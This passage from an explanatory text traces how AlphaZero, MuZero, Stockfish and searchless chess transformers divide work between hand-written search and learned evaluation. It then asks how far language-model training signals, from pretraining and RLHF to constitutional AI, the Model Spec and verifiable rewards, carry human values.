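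AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours it played like a beginner, capturing stones wherever it could. After 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones would survive. It found several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later switched to variations nobody had known. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern that can run across the whole board, surprisingly late, though human players learn them early.

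### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi. DeepMind changed the value estimate to allow for draws and removed a technique that depended on the symmetry of the Go board. AlphaGo Zero had replaced its self-play network only when a new version won more than 55% of test games, but AlphaZero updated one network continually. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, with nearly identical settings.

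AlphaZero's main opponent in chess was Stockfish, the winner of a leading computer championship in 2016. Like Deep Blue, Stockfish used alpha-beta search and an evaluation function with features that people had designed. AlphaZero overtook it after four hours of training. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 of those 28 games as white, which has the advantage of moving first.

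AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second in that match, while Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero searched much more selectively. The figures don't measure how much computing each program did, because running a deep network on a position takes far more arithmetic than applying Stockfish's formula, and AlphaZero ran its network on four TPUs.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish by a smaller margin in a longer match. In the final 2018 paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report 1,000 games with three hours per player and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored 57.5%, compared with 64% in the earlier match. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, and it still beat Stockfish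 with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the champion program.

### What the programmers supplied

| Supplied by programmers | Learned from self-play |
|---|---|
| The rules of the game | How promising each move is |
| The format for positions and moves | How good each position is |
| The search procedure and selection rule | |
| The network's layout and the training method | |
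| The reward for winning, drawing or losing | |

The learned column is short, but its entries replace nearly everything that a chess book teaches and that Deep Blue's designers put in by hand, including piece values and the choice of openings.

During a search, AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to list the legal moves, work out the position after each one, and tell when a game has ended and who has won.

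The input and output formats also contain knowledge of the game. The network receives a chess position as 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares. One grid marks the player's own pawns, for example, and others record the previous seven positions or whether castling is still legal. The output has 73 grids, each for one type of move, such as "three squares diagonally forward to the right" or one of the knight's eight jumps. With 64 starting squares, that makes 4,672 possible moves, and the program sets the probability of any illegal move to zero. The exact format was not crucial. When DeepMind tried a plain list of moves instead, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same.

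People also chose the reward. If they had reversed its sign, the same procedure would have trained a program to lose, much like Samuel's "give-away" checkers. But nobody judged moves or positions during training. Although people invented chess, a program can compute who has won a game without human judgment. AlphaZero therefore combines a hand-written search with an evaluation learned from a signal that was not human-derived. AlphaGo's training signal was partly human-derived, although Go players' moves carry little information about what the players care about beyond the game.

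### Was AlphaZero a blank slate?

The AlphaGo Zero paper claimed in its title to do "without human knowledge", and in its text to start *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that what any thinking system can do depends on four things: the algorithms built into it, the built-in formats in which it represents things, its built-in knowledge, and its experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience and a simple rule for adjusting weights. AlphaGo Zero had much more:

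- **Tree search.** Programmers wrote the MCTS procedure, and nothing in training could have produced it.
- **Convolution.** The network's layers apply the same small pattern detector at every point on the board, so a shape learned in one corner is recognisable in another.
- **The rules and the board.** The program had both from the start and did not have to work them out by watching games.
- **Symmetry.** A Go position means the same thing when someone rotates or reflects the board, and AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training examples from each position. DeepMind dropped the trick for chess, where it would have done harm, and Marcus pointed out that this decision also took human knowledge.

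Marcus added that the team included experienced designers of Go programs and the European champion Fan Hui. Marcus contrasted AlphaGo with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no game rules or tree search and received only the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. He suspected that this simpler system would have failed at Go, and concluded that AlphaGo showed "the power of building in the right stuff". He also regarded AlphaGo as a hybrid of learning and older symbolic methods.

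DeepMind disclosed all of this. The AlphaGo Zero paper lists the knowledge that the program used, including the rules, the grid and the symmetries. It uses "human knowledge" to mean knowledge of Go beyond those points: example games, strategic advice and hand-crafted features. The 2018 paper defines "tabula rasa" as without domain-specific human knowledge or data, and offers the algorithm's success in three games as evidence.

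The two sides mostly agreed about what the programmers had put in, but disagreed about whether a general method such as tree search counts as knowledge. If it doesn't, DeepMind has a good case. AlphaZero did without the symmetry trick and still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero after the same number of training steps. Its network design also worked in chess and shogi, although it suits Go better. But all three are two-player board games with no chance and no hidden information, and looking ahead works especially well in such games. Marcus was right that success in them could not show that the same built-in parts would be enough for other problems. The phrase "without human knowledge" is also misleading to readers who don't know how much a search procedure contributes.

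### MuZero's learned model of the game

Marcus complained that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a game. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in November 2019, partly answered this. It searches with a model of the game that it has learned, which consists of three connected functions:

- The **representation function** turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- The **dynamics function** takes a hidden state and a possible move and outputs the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward.
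- The **prediction function** takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

When MuZero considers a knight move, its dynamics function produces a new list of numbers, called the hidden state, and the search continues from there. It doesn't use the rules to work out the new position. In training, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game and runs its model through five of the moves played. The loss compares the model's outputs at each step with the search probabilities, the later result and the reward from the real game. The hidden state doesn't have to describe a chessboard, as long as it contains what the model needs to make those predictions accurately.

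Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Go, MuZero played as well as a program that used the exact rules, even when it searched for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Small errors in its learned model therefore did not add up over the longer search. The same algorithm also set a new record across 57 Atari games. MuZero needed fewer built-in rules than AlphaZero, although Marcus had expected a system for both board games and video games to need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's earlier systems. DeepMind did adjust some settings for the Atari games, such as the number of simulations.

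MuZero still depended on the rules indirectly. It learned from real games, in which a conventional program applied the rules, produced each new position and determined the result. DeepMind's programmers still wrote the tree search and set the reward.

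## Do search-based game players count as old-fashioned AI?

AlphaZero and MuZero both combine a hand-written search with a learned evaluation. Whether such programs count as old-fashioned AI depends on what the term means, and people have used it in at least four senses.

### Rival criteria

Haugeland coined the name "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI) for AI that reasons with explicit symbols, and Boden (2014), in *GOFAI*, also uses it for classical, symbolic AI. There is a good case that search belongs to this tradition. Alongside the physical symbol system hypothesis, Newell and Simon (1976) proposed a second hypothesis, that symbol systems solve problems by search, generating and modifying symbol structures until they reach a solution. A chess program does much the same when it stores the board as a structure of symbols, applies legal moves to get new boards, and compares the results.

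By this criterion, all of Deep Blue is old-fashioned AI, and so is AlphaZero's tree search. AlphaZero's network is not, because its weights aren't symbols for things like rooks or open files. Some people go further and call any program that uses minimax or Monte Carlo tree search old-fashioned AI, which would surprise anyone who associates the term with expert systems and logical reasoning.

Another criterion is whether a program improves through people's work or through computing time. On this view, old-fashioned AI is the kind in which people did most of the work, by writing rules, compiling facts, choosing features and adjusting weights. That approach made sense when computing was expensive, but less so as it got cheaper. Deep Blue's largely hand-written evaluation counts as old-fashioned, and AlphaZero's does not. Search is harder to classify because people write the procedure, but a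 faster computer then makes it play better without any more work from them.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computing had beaten methods that relied on people's knowledge of the subject. He named two such general methods, search and learning. Chess was one of his examples. Many researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and they were dismayed when a machine based on massive, deep search beat Kasparov in 1997.

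Sutton sees Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, which people often cite as the great success of old-fashioned AI, as a defeat for hand-coded knowledge. Deep Blue doesn't fit this view neatly, because it relied on a lot of hand-written chess knowledge as well as search.

The remaining option is to say that a program can be both old-fashioned and learned AI. Marcus regarded AlphaGo and its successors as hybrids, close to the kind of system he had been recommending, with deep learning embedded in a symbolic structure. Researchers who combine neural networks with symbolic methods call their field neuro-symbolic AI. In a classification by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, "Symbolic[Neuro]" means a symbolic program that calls a neural network as a subroutine, and AlphaGo is the standard example. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) lists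 the same class among five ways of combining the two approaches in systems that write computer programs.

| Criterion | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | Stockfish in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses explicit symbols and search | Yes | In its search only | In its search only |
| People did most of the optimising | Yes, for the evaluation | No | Not for the evaluation |
| Relies on built-in knowledge of the game | Yes, in its evaluation | Little beyond the rules and the board | Some, in the network's inputs |
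| Combines symbolic and neural parts | No | Yes | Yes |

Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, avoids such mixed answers by classifying whole systems. Lyre classifies Deep Blue as GOFAI, with a "rule-based" strategy, and AlphaZero as deep learning, with a "self-learning" one. Lyre separates them because Deep Blue could only work within what people had programmed, while AlphaZero improved by playing itself.

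That is a real difference between the two evaluations, but the classification leaves out AlphaZero's search, which people also programmed. Logistello, an Othello program that combined alpha-beta search with learned weights, does not clearly fit the classification either. Lyre adds that Deep Blue could play only chess, while AlphaZero is "potentially generalizable". AlphaZero's training method did carry over from chess to Go, but Marcus points out that each trained version is tied to one game and cannot even handle a board of a different size without retraining. Alpha-beta search also carries over from one game to another.

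The computer scientist Drew McDermott rejected the label in a 2015 paper, *GOFAI Considered Harmful (And Mythical)*. He argued that it names a school of AI that never existed in the form its critics describe. Samuel's checkers program, one of the best-known AI programs of its time, gives this view some support. It was already learning its weights in 1959, so it doesn't count as old-fashioned AI if the term means AI without learning.

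### How Stockfish replaced its evaluation

Stockfish is a useful test case because its developers replaced the evaluation and kept the search. Until 2020, the program scored positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand from chess concepts. They tuned it on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays huge numbers of games between versions of the program.

On 6 August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network as an alternative. They called it NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", and *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the idea came from shogi programs. An alpha-beta search has to score millions of positions a second, far too many for a network like AlphaZero's. But a typical move changes only a small part of the board. If a knight moves, the program can update the parts of the network's calculation that depend on the knight and reuse the rest.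 That makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

In a test of 60,000 very fast games, the version with the network scored 63% against the version with the hand-written formula, a lead of about 93 rating points. The network was still off by default. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first official release to use it by default, though it still included the hand-written formula.

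For the next three years Stockfish contained both the formula and the network. Use of the formula shrank to positions in which one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. The developers then deleted it, explaining in a note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* that it made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code and that removing it lowered the program's rating by only about two points. That drop reflects only the limited use the formula still had. *SF wiki exploration* quotes Stockfish's documentation, which rates the formula about 250 points below the network.

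Sources give different dates for the removal of Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation. The documentation gives August 2023, but by 13 July the developers were already tidying up after the removal, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023). The Chessprogramming wiki credits the change to Stockfish 16, released on 30 June 2023, while the project's release notes credit it to Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, mistakenly describe Stockfish 17 as still relying on handcrafted evaluation functions with some support from a network.

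People still put chess knowledge into the program, but now they do it through the network's inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, dropped the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Samuel's checkers program divided the work in much the same way, with Samuel supplying the features and the program learning how to weight them.

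Like Deep Blue, Stockfish also relies on fast search. On the best hardware it can examine more than 500 million positions a second, and the project reports that it consistently wins the championships for chess programs. Alpha-beta search therefore remained useful after AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, although the hand-written formula became obsolete.

### Playing without search

DeepMind tried the opposite experiment with AlphaGo in 2016, keeping the network and removing the search. Silver and colleagues reported that the policy network, after training on human games and then on self-play, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source Go program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move. The network's training didn't use tree search either, since the self-play stage rewarded it only for winning or losing. Very little about this player was old-fashioned by any of the four criteria.

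*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to play chess without search. The network had 270 million weights. For its training data, Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. That produced 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken a single computer about 8,864 days.

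The transformer learned to predict these scores from the position and the proposed move. It divides the range of winning chances, from 0% to 100%, into 128 intervals and outputs a probability for each. If it splits its probability evenly between a 60% and a 70% chance of winning, the move's score is 65%. The program scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without searching through possible replies.

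The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It could not have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. But its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ratings from different groups of opponents aren't directly comparable, and the lower figure is the better guide to how it compares with chess engines.

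Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that recreates AlphaZero's approach, with and without their search:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

With search, each program was rated more than 400 points higher than its better network alone. Search mattered especially in positions with only one good move. AlphaZero's policy network solved 56.1% of the puzzles by itself, and the full program solved 95.6%.

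The value networks' results slightly understate the contribution of search, because a value network scores positions rather than moves. To choose a move, the program has to try each legal one and score the position that follows. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe this as imitating a search one move deep. Their own transformer did well without this step. It reached 2347 on Ruoss and colleagues' scale by playing the move to which its policy gave the highest probability.

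These chess networks still learned much of their play from search. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer learned from scores that Stockfish had computed by searching. Monroe and Chalmers trained theirs on 500 million self-play games in which an earlier network had searched about 600 positions before each move. AlphaZero's networks learned from the visit counts of its own search. In all three cases, the network learned to estimate quickly what a search would find. The transformer copied Stockfish imperfectly. When Stockfish played with the same time limit it had used for scoring, a twentieth of a second per legal move, its tournament rating was 2711, about 400 points above the transformer's.

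A network can also correctly evaluate some positions that a search misjudges. In one game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela was losing but set up a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break into. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and scored its own position at +7. A score of +3 normally means a chance of winning above 99%, but Stockfish's score stayed above that for more than 100 moves and the game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers' network, without any search, gave the position a 76.3% chance of ending in a draw. Fortresses are hard for a search because the attacker still has the extra material at the end of every line it examines, and the lack of progress takes a very long time to show. The developers of Stockfish say that version 18 evaluates fortresses much better.

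### Unfamiliar positions

A hand-written search applies the same rules to any position, however odd, whereas a network has learned from particular examples. To test how much this matters, Mészáros and colleagues trained a 270-million-weight transformer to copy Stockfish's preferred moves, after removing all positions with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, from the training data. The program did not check whether the transformer's moves were legal, so it also had to learn the rules from examples.

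The model learned the rules of chess well. All its moves were legal in ordinary test positions, and at least 96% were legal in five of the six sets of unfamiliar positions. In the sixth set, which had boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal. The model was much worse at choosing good moves on those boards, where it picked Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time, compared with 56.3% in ordinary positions.

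The researchers then entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess, it came third of the six players. In Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, it came fifth. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing them all.

This suggests that the transformer's skill depended more on familiar patterns than a searching program's does. But on Lichess, where it played a mixture of people and programs, its ratings for ordinary chess and Chess960 were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that this is because human players also rely on remembered openings, so the shuffled start hurts both sides. Their transformer was much weaker than Ruoss and colleagues', and a stronger one might adapt better.

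Ordinary Stockfish, the hand-written program, can't play Horde because its programmers made checkmate the goal and White has no king to checkmate. The researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version adapted for chess variants. The transformer had never seen the game either, but it won 76 of its 250 games as Black, helped by the general habit of capturing pieces.

### Look-ahead inside a network

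A chess network may still look ahead when it plays without a search procedure. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that one of Leela's networks represents future moves internally. They trained a small separate program to read the network's internal numbers while it was choosing a move. In positions with a single clear best line, this program could identify the move the player would make on the following turn with 92% accuracy. Altering the numbers for the squares involved in later moves also changed the network's choice, so the network was using that information.

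*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) followed the calculation in a newer Leela network in more detail. Single units in such a network usually respond to a mixture of things, so the researchers built an approximate copy of each layer out of many more units, only a few of which are active at any time. Many of the new units had a recognisable meaning. For example, one responded to the opponent's knights and another to the squares a player's own bishop could reach. The researchers then switched units off and measured how the probability of a move changed, which let them trace what information had led to the move.

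In one position they studied, White can checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for a different queen capture. The trace showed that the network had carried the information about the bishop across the board to where it was needed, and had taken account of a black rook that seemed to defend. It had also given too much weight to a defensive problem around White's pawn on g2, which favoured a more cautious move.

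These calculations concern attack and defence and are about what could happen next, but they don't look much like a tree search. Lin and colleagues found that the network worked on different candidate moves largely in parallel, while MCTS follows one line at a time. The network also had no exact way to confirm a checkmate. Any program that applied the rules to each legal move would have found this checkmate immediately.

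The evidence comes from close study of a small number of positions, so it doesn't establish how often or how far Leela's networks look ahead. It still challenges the idea that looking ahead is itself old-fashioned. Programmers wrote AlphaZero's search, while gradient descent produced whatever look-ahead Leela's network does. Both consider future moves, so if only one is old-fashioned, the difference lies in where the procedure came from and how it works.

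### What the label leaves open

The label "old-fashioned" is therefore clearest when applied to parts of a system. Whether someone calls AlphaZero as a whole old-fashioned depends mostly on whether they think its search or its evaluation is the important part. The table of ratings gives some reason to think both matter, since AlphaZero's network plays well by itself and much better with the search.

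No definition of old-fashioned AI covers where a learned part got its training signal. Stockfish has had a learned evaluation since 2020, but the source of its training signal has changed. The first networks learned from scores that Stockfish itself had given to millions of positions after a moderately deep search. That version of Stockfish used human chess heuristics, as Ruoss and colleagues note, so the networks indirectly learned what experts had written about king safety and pawns. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and had a Leela network rescore all of them. Leela follows AlphaZero's method, so these scores come mainly from the results of self-play games.

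Between 2020 and 2026, much of the human chess knowledge dropped out of Stockfish's training signal, but the program still evaluated positions with a neural network and searched with alpha-beta. A training signal could just as easily come to depend more on human input. For example, a program could use MCTS to explore possible answers to a question and score them with a network trained on which answers people preferred. Its search would be as hand-written as AlphaZero's, but its evaluation would depend entirely on human preferences.

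## Are today's AI models trained on signals that carry human values?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Developers train it in stages that use different training signals. In some stages, the signal depends heavily on what people prefer. In others, a program computes it, much as the rules of chess determined AlphaZero's reward. Developers differ in how they order and mix the stages.

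### Predicting human text

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model goes through an enormous collection of text and predicts each word from the words before it. The text itself supplies the correct answer, and the loss for each word is:

loss = −log(the probability the model gave to the word that came next)

Suppose an internet forum post begins "Anyone who hands in a lost wallet is a", and the next word is "fool". If the model gives "fool" a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.30. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise that probability, and at 20% the loss would be 1.61. Another page may continue the same words with "hero", and training on that page lowers the probability of "fool". The surrounding text helps the model tell the two cases apart, so it learns to predict "fool" after a string of cynical posts and "hero" in a children's story.

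This signal is human-derived, since people wrote most of the text, and it holds a great deal of information about what people value. But the loss is calculated the same way for a cruel sentence as for a kind one. Much of the text also has little to do with values. If people's preferences changed and the facts stayed the same, the forum post might be different, but a table of boiling points would not. Developers add their own value judgement when they decide which pages to leave out. If they left out the cynical forum, the model would predict "hero" more often.

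### Imitating demonstrations

A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper does. To get answers instead, developers train the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with suitable replies. The loss is the same as before, but it now applies only to the reply. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, write it like this for reasoning problems:

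loss = −average of log π(*c*\*, *y*\* | *x*)

Here *x* is the question, *c*\* is a worked line of reasoning, *y*\* is the correct answer, and π is the probability the model assigns to producing both. The demonstrations come from human experts or from a stronger AI model, whose replies derive from humans only indirectly.

How strongly a demonstration carries human values depends on the prompt. Mathematicians with very different outlooks would solve an equation in much the same way, but people replying to someone whose father has just died might disagree about whether to offer comfort, practical advice or both. In both cases, the reply is in the data because somebody thought it worth copying, unlike the forum post about the wallet.

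But demonstrations are expensive. Zhao and colleagues point out that work by human experts doesn't scale well, and that developers of the most advanced models have no stronger model to copy.

### Choosing between answers

People can often tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't have written either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability. As *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes, developers first collect many crowdworkers' choices between pairs of texts and use them to train a reward model, a network that can score any text. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers that score well.

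Like the network in Tesauro's comparison training, the reward model gives each option a score, *r*. A formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of A gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To train the reward model, the algorithm compares these predictions with the choices people made. The loss is again minus the logarithm of a probability, here the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If A is one point ahead and the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the algorithm moves the two scores closer together.

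Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. The scores therefore rank answers without showing whether any of them is good.

Reward models also merge the views of different people. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 prefer A. The best-fitting gap between the answers' scores is about 1. It would be the same if all 100 found the choice close or if 73 firmly wanted a short answer and 27 firmly wanted a detailed one. Lambert and colleagues ask whose values such a model contains. They add that people's preferences drift over time, whereas reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. They call the network a "reward model of preference" because it works as a target for training and may not represent human values accurately.

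In the second step, the algorithm adjusts the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of [ *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × log( π(*y* | *x*) / π_start(*y* | *x*) ) ]

The prompt is *x* and the model's answer is *y*. The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually the one that learned from demonstrations. It compares the probabilities that the current model (π) and the starting model (π_start) give to the answer. The constant *β* sets the strength of this penalty.

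If *β* is 0.1 and training has raised an answer's probability from 1% to 4%, the ratio is 4, its logarithm is 1.39, and the penalty is about 0.14. An answer with a score of 2 is then left with 1.86. If the starting model had given the same answer a probability of only 0.001%, the ratio would be 4,000 and the penalty 0.83, leaving 1.17. An answer that the starting model would almost never have produced therefore needs a much higher score to be worth reinforcing. Developers include the penalty because the reward model learned from fairly ordinary answers, and its scores for very unusual text can be badly wrong.

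The size of *β* also affects how closely the model reflects disagreement among the raters. For example, the starting model might give only two answers, A and B, each with a probability of 50%, and A might score one point higher than B. The best policy under this objective multiplies each starting probability by e^(*r*/*β*) and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With *β* at 1, the model gives A 73% of the time, which matches the raters' split. With *β* at 0.1, it gives A more than 99.99% of the time, even though 27% of the raters preferred B.

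Raters' choices are the signal in language model training that comes most directly from people and most reflects their values. In some of these choices, though, raters are mainly reporting facts. A rater who prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia is doing much the same job as someone who labels a photograph "cat".

### Human opponents and human raters

Involving people in training does not guarantee that the training signal carries what they want. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a thought experiment in which someone hires Go players, from complete beginners to experts, and trains a version of AlphaZero entirely on games against them, with no self-play. Everything else stays the same, including the reward for winning.

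Human behaviour would then shape every game the program learned from. But the program would learn to beat the players by exploiting their weaknesses, perhaps with strategies that none of them would have thought of. It would not imitate them, take their advice or do what they wanted. The chess program KnightCap learned in a similar way on internet servers.

Suppose the hired players want the program to play cautiously. They can influence only the result of the game, so they would have to start losing on purpose whenever the program made a cautious move. If the program was already certain to win, their bad moves would make no difference. If a move was only fairly cautious, they would have to play only slightly worse, which is hard to judge. Caution is also a feature of a whole game, so it isn't clear when the players should start to lose. A rater in RLHF avoids these problems by choosing the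 more cautious of two answers, and the algorithm then makes similar answers more likely.

Byrnes used the comparison to argue that parents don't train their children the way developers train a network. In his view, evolution built the reward into the child's brain, and parents are more like the hired Go players than the raters.

In both cases people affect what the system learns, but only the raters decide what earns a reward. A program that negotiated with human sellers and earned more reward for a lower price would also learn from people who didn't decide its reward. Its training records would be full of human conversation, but it would learn to get lower prices at the sellers' expense.

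### Written principles and AI feedback

Collecting human comparisons is slow, so developers also have AI models compare answers. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced one version of this method in 2022 and called it constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, called the constitution. The model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers, as they would on demonstrations. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, and the rest of the process works like RLHF. In the original version, AI models compared answers for harmlessness, while people compared them for helpfulness.

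A machine produces this signal directly, but people wrote the principles, and the grader learned what words like "harmful" mean from human text. The signal therefore carries values that come indirectly from people. The grader can apply a principle to far more cases than people could check, but it has no new information about what people want. If a principle is unclear, the grader falls back on whatever it learned in its own training.

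OpenAI first published a longer document, the Model Spec, in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and testing models. OpenAI wrote it mainly for people to read, and left out exact training recipes because they may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. One technique OpenAI names is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason from written policies before it answers. OpenAI considers this technique helpful but not a complete solution.

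The Spec contains examples that pair a good reply with a bad one. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model starts on the plan in the good reply, but in the bad one it insists on discussing the ethics of tobacco first. This pair has the same form as a rater's comparison, and the choice of the better reply depends on values, since many people would prefer that the model raise the ethics.

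OpenAI accepts this. It argues that what counts as "helpful and safe" is the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making", but that a capable model can often manage without detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics. For example, the Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering a hard calculation. Models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning, because it leads to more correct answers. Learning to calculate correctly would not settle how a model should answer the tobacco question.

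On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that, as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style.

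*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it does not want a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or one that privately decides what a user "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but the decision stays with the user. A quick thumbs-up measures immediate approval, so training towards the new Spec would also need a signal that reflects what people would endorse after thinking it over.

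OpenAI has not made public how it intends to get such a signal. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company has been exploring new training methods to help models learn the five values and will share results later. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticises OpenAI for removing material about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity from the Spec as though it were a matter of style. The Spec remains a set of principles for action, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character and virtue. He also argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The arithmetic of training supports this criticism, because if a model already gives the right reply a probability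 of 99%, the loss is only 0.01 and the weights barely move.

### Rewards that a program computes

For a mathematics problem or a programming task, developers can leave the judging to a program. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. A program then compares the answer with a known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and returns a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The objective is to make the average reward as high as possible:

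average of *r*(*y*, *y*\*)

The formula contains the model's answer, *y*, and the correct one, *y*\*. It omits the worked reasoning, *c*\*, that appeared in the loss for demonstrations, so the model has to work out for itself how to reach the answer.

In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each question, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt then counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, so everything the model wrote in the two correct attempts becomes more likely and everything in the other six becomes less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

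The reward itself contains almost no information about human values. The answer to an equation doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and the check doesn't measure whether the reasoning was clear, polite or honest. People still have some influence, because they choose the questions and usually supply the reference answers, and software tests reflect what somebody wanted the software to do. Zhao and colleagues regard this dependence on collections of human-made problems as the method's main limit, because good problems take expert effort to write.

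Some developers skip the demonstrations and apply verifiable rewards directly to a pretrained model. Researchers call this the "zero" setting. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a pretrained language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

### Tasks that a model sets itself

Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the human-made problems too. In their system, Absolute Zero Reasoner, one language model both sets programming tasks and solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Take a program that adds up the even numbers in a list. With the input 1, 2, 3, 4, its output is 6. The system can turn this into three kinds of task:

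- **Predict the output.** The model sees the program and the list and has to answer 6.
- **Find an input.** The model sees the program and the number 6. The list 1, 2, 3, 4 is correct, but so is a list containing only 6, because the checker runs the program on whatever the model proposes.
- **Write the program.** The model sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and its program has to give the right outputs for other inputs that it hasn't seen.

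Before accepting a new task, ordinary Python software runs the proposed program to get the true output, rejects programs that use certain risky packages, and runs the program again to make sure the output doesn't change. For the solver, a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The reward for setting a task depends on how often the solver succeeds:

task-setting reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the success rate is 0% or 100%

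A task that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns 0.75, and one that it gets right nine times in ten earns 0.1. An impossible task earns nothing. This pushes the model towards problems it can barely solve, and the problems get harder as it improves. Self-play gave AlphaZero a similar benefit, since its opponent was always about equally strong.

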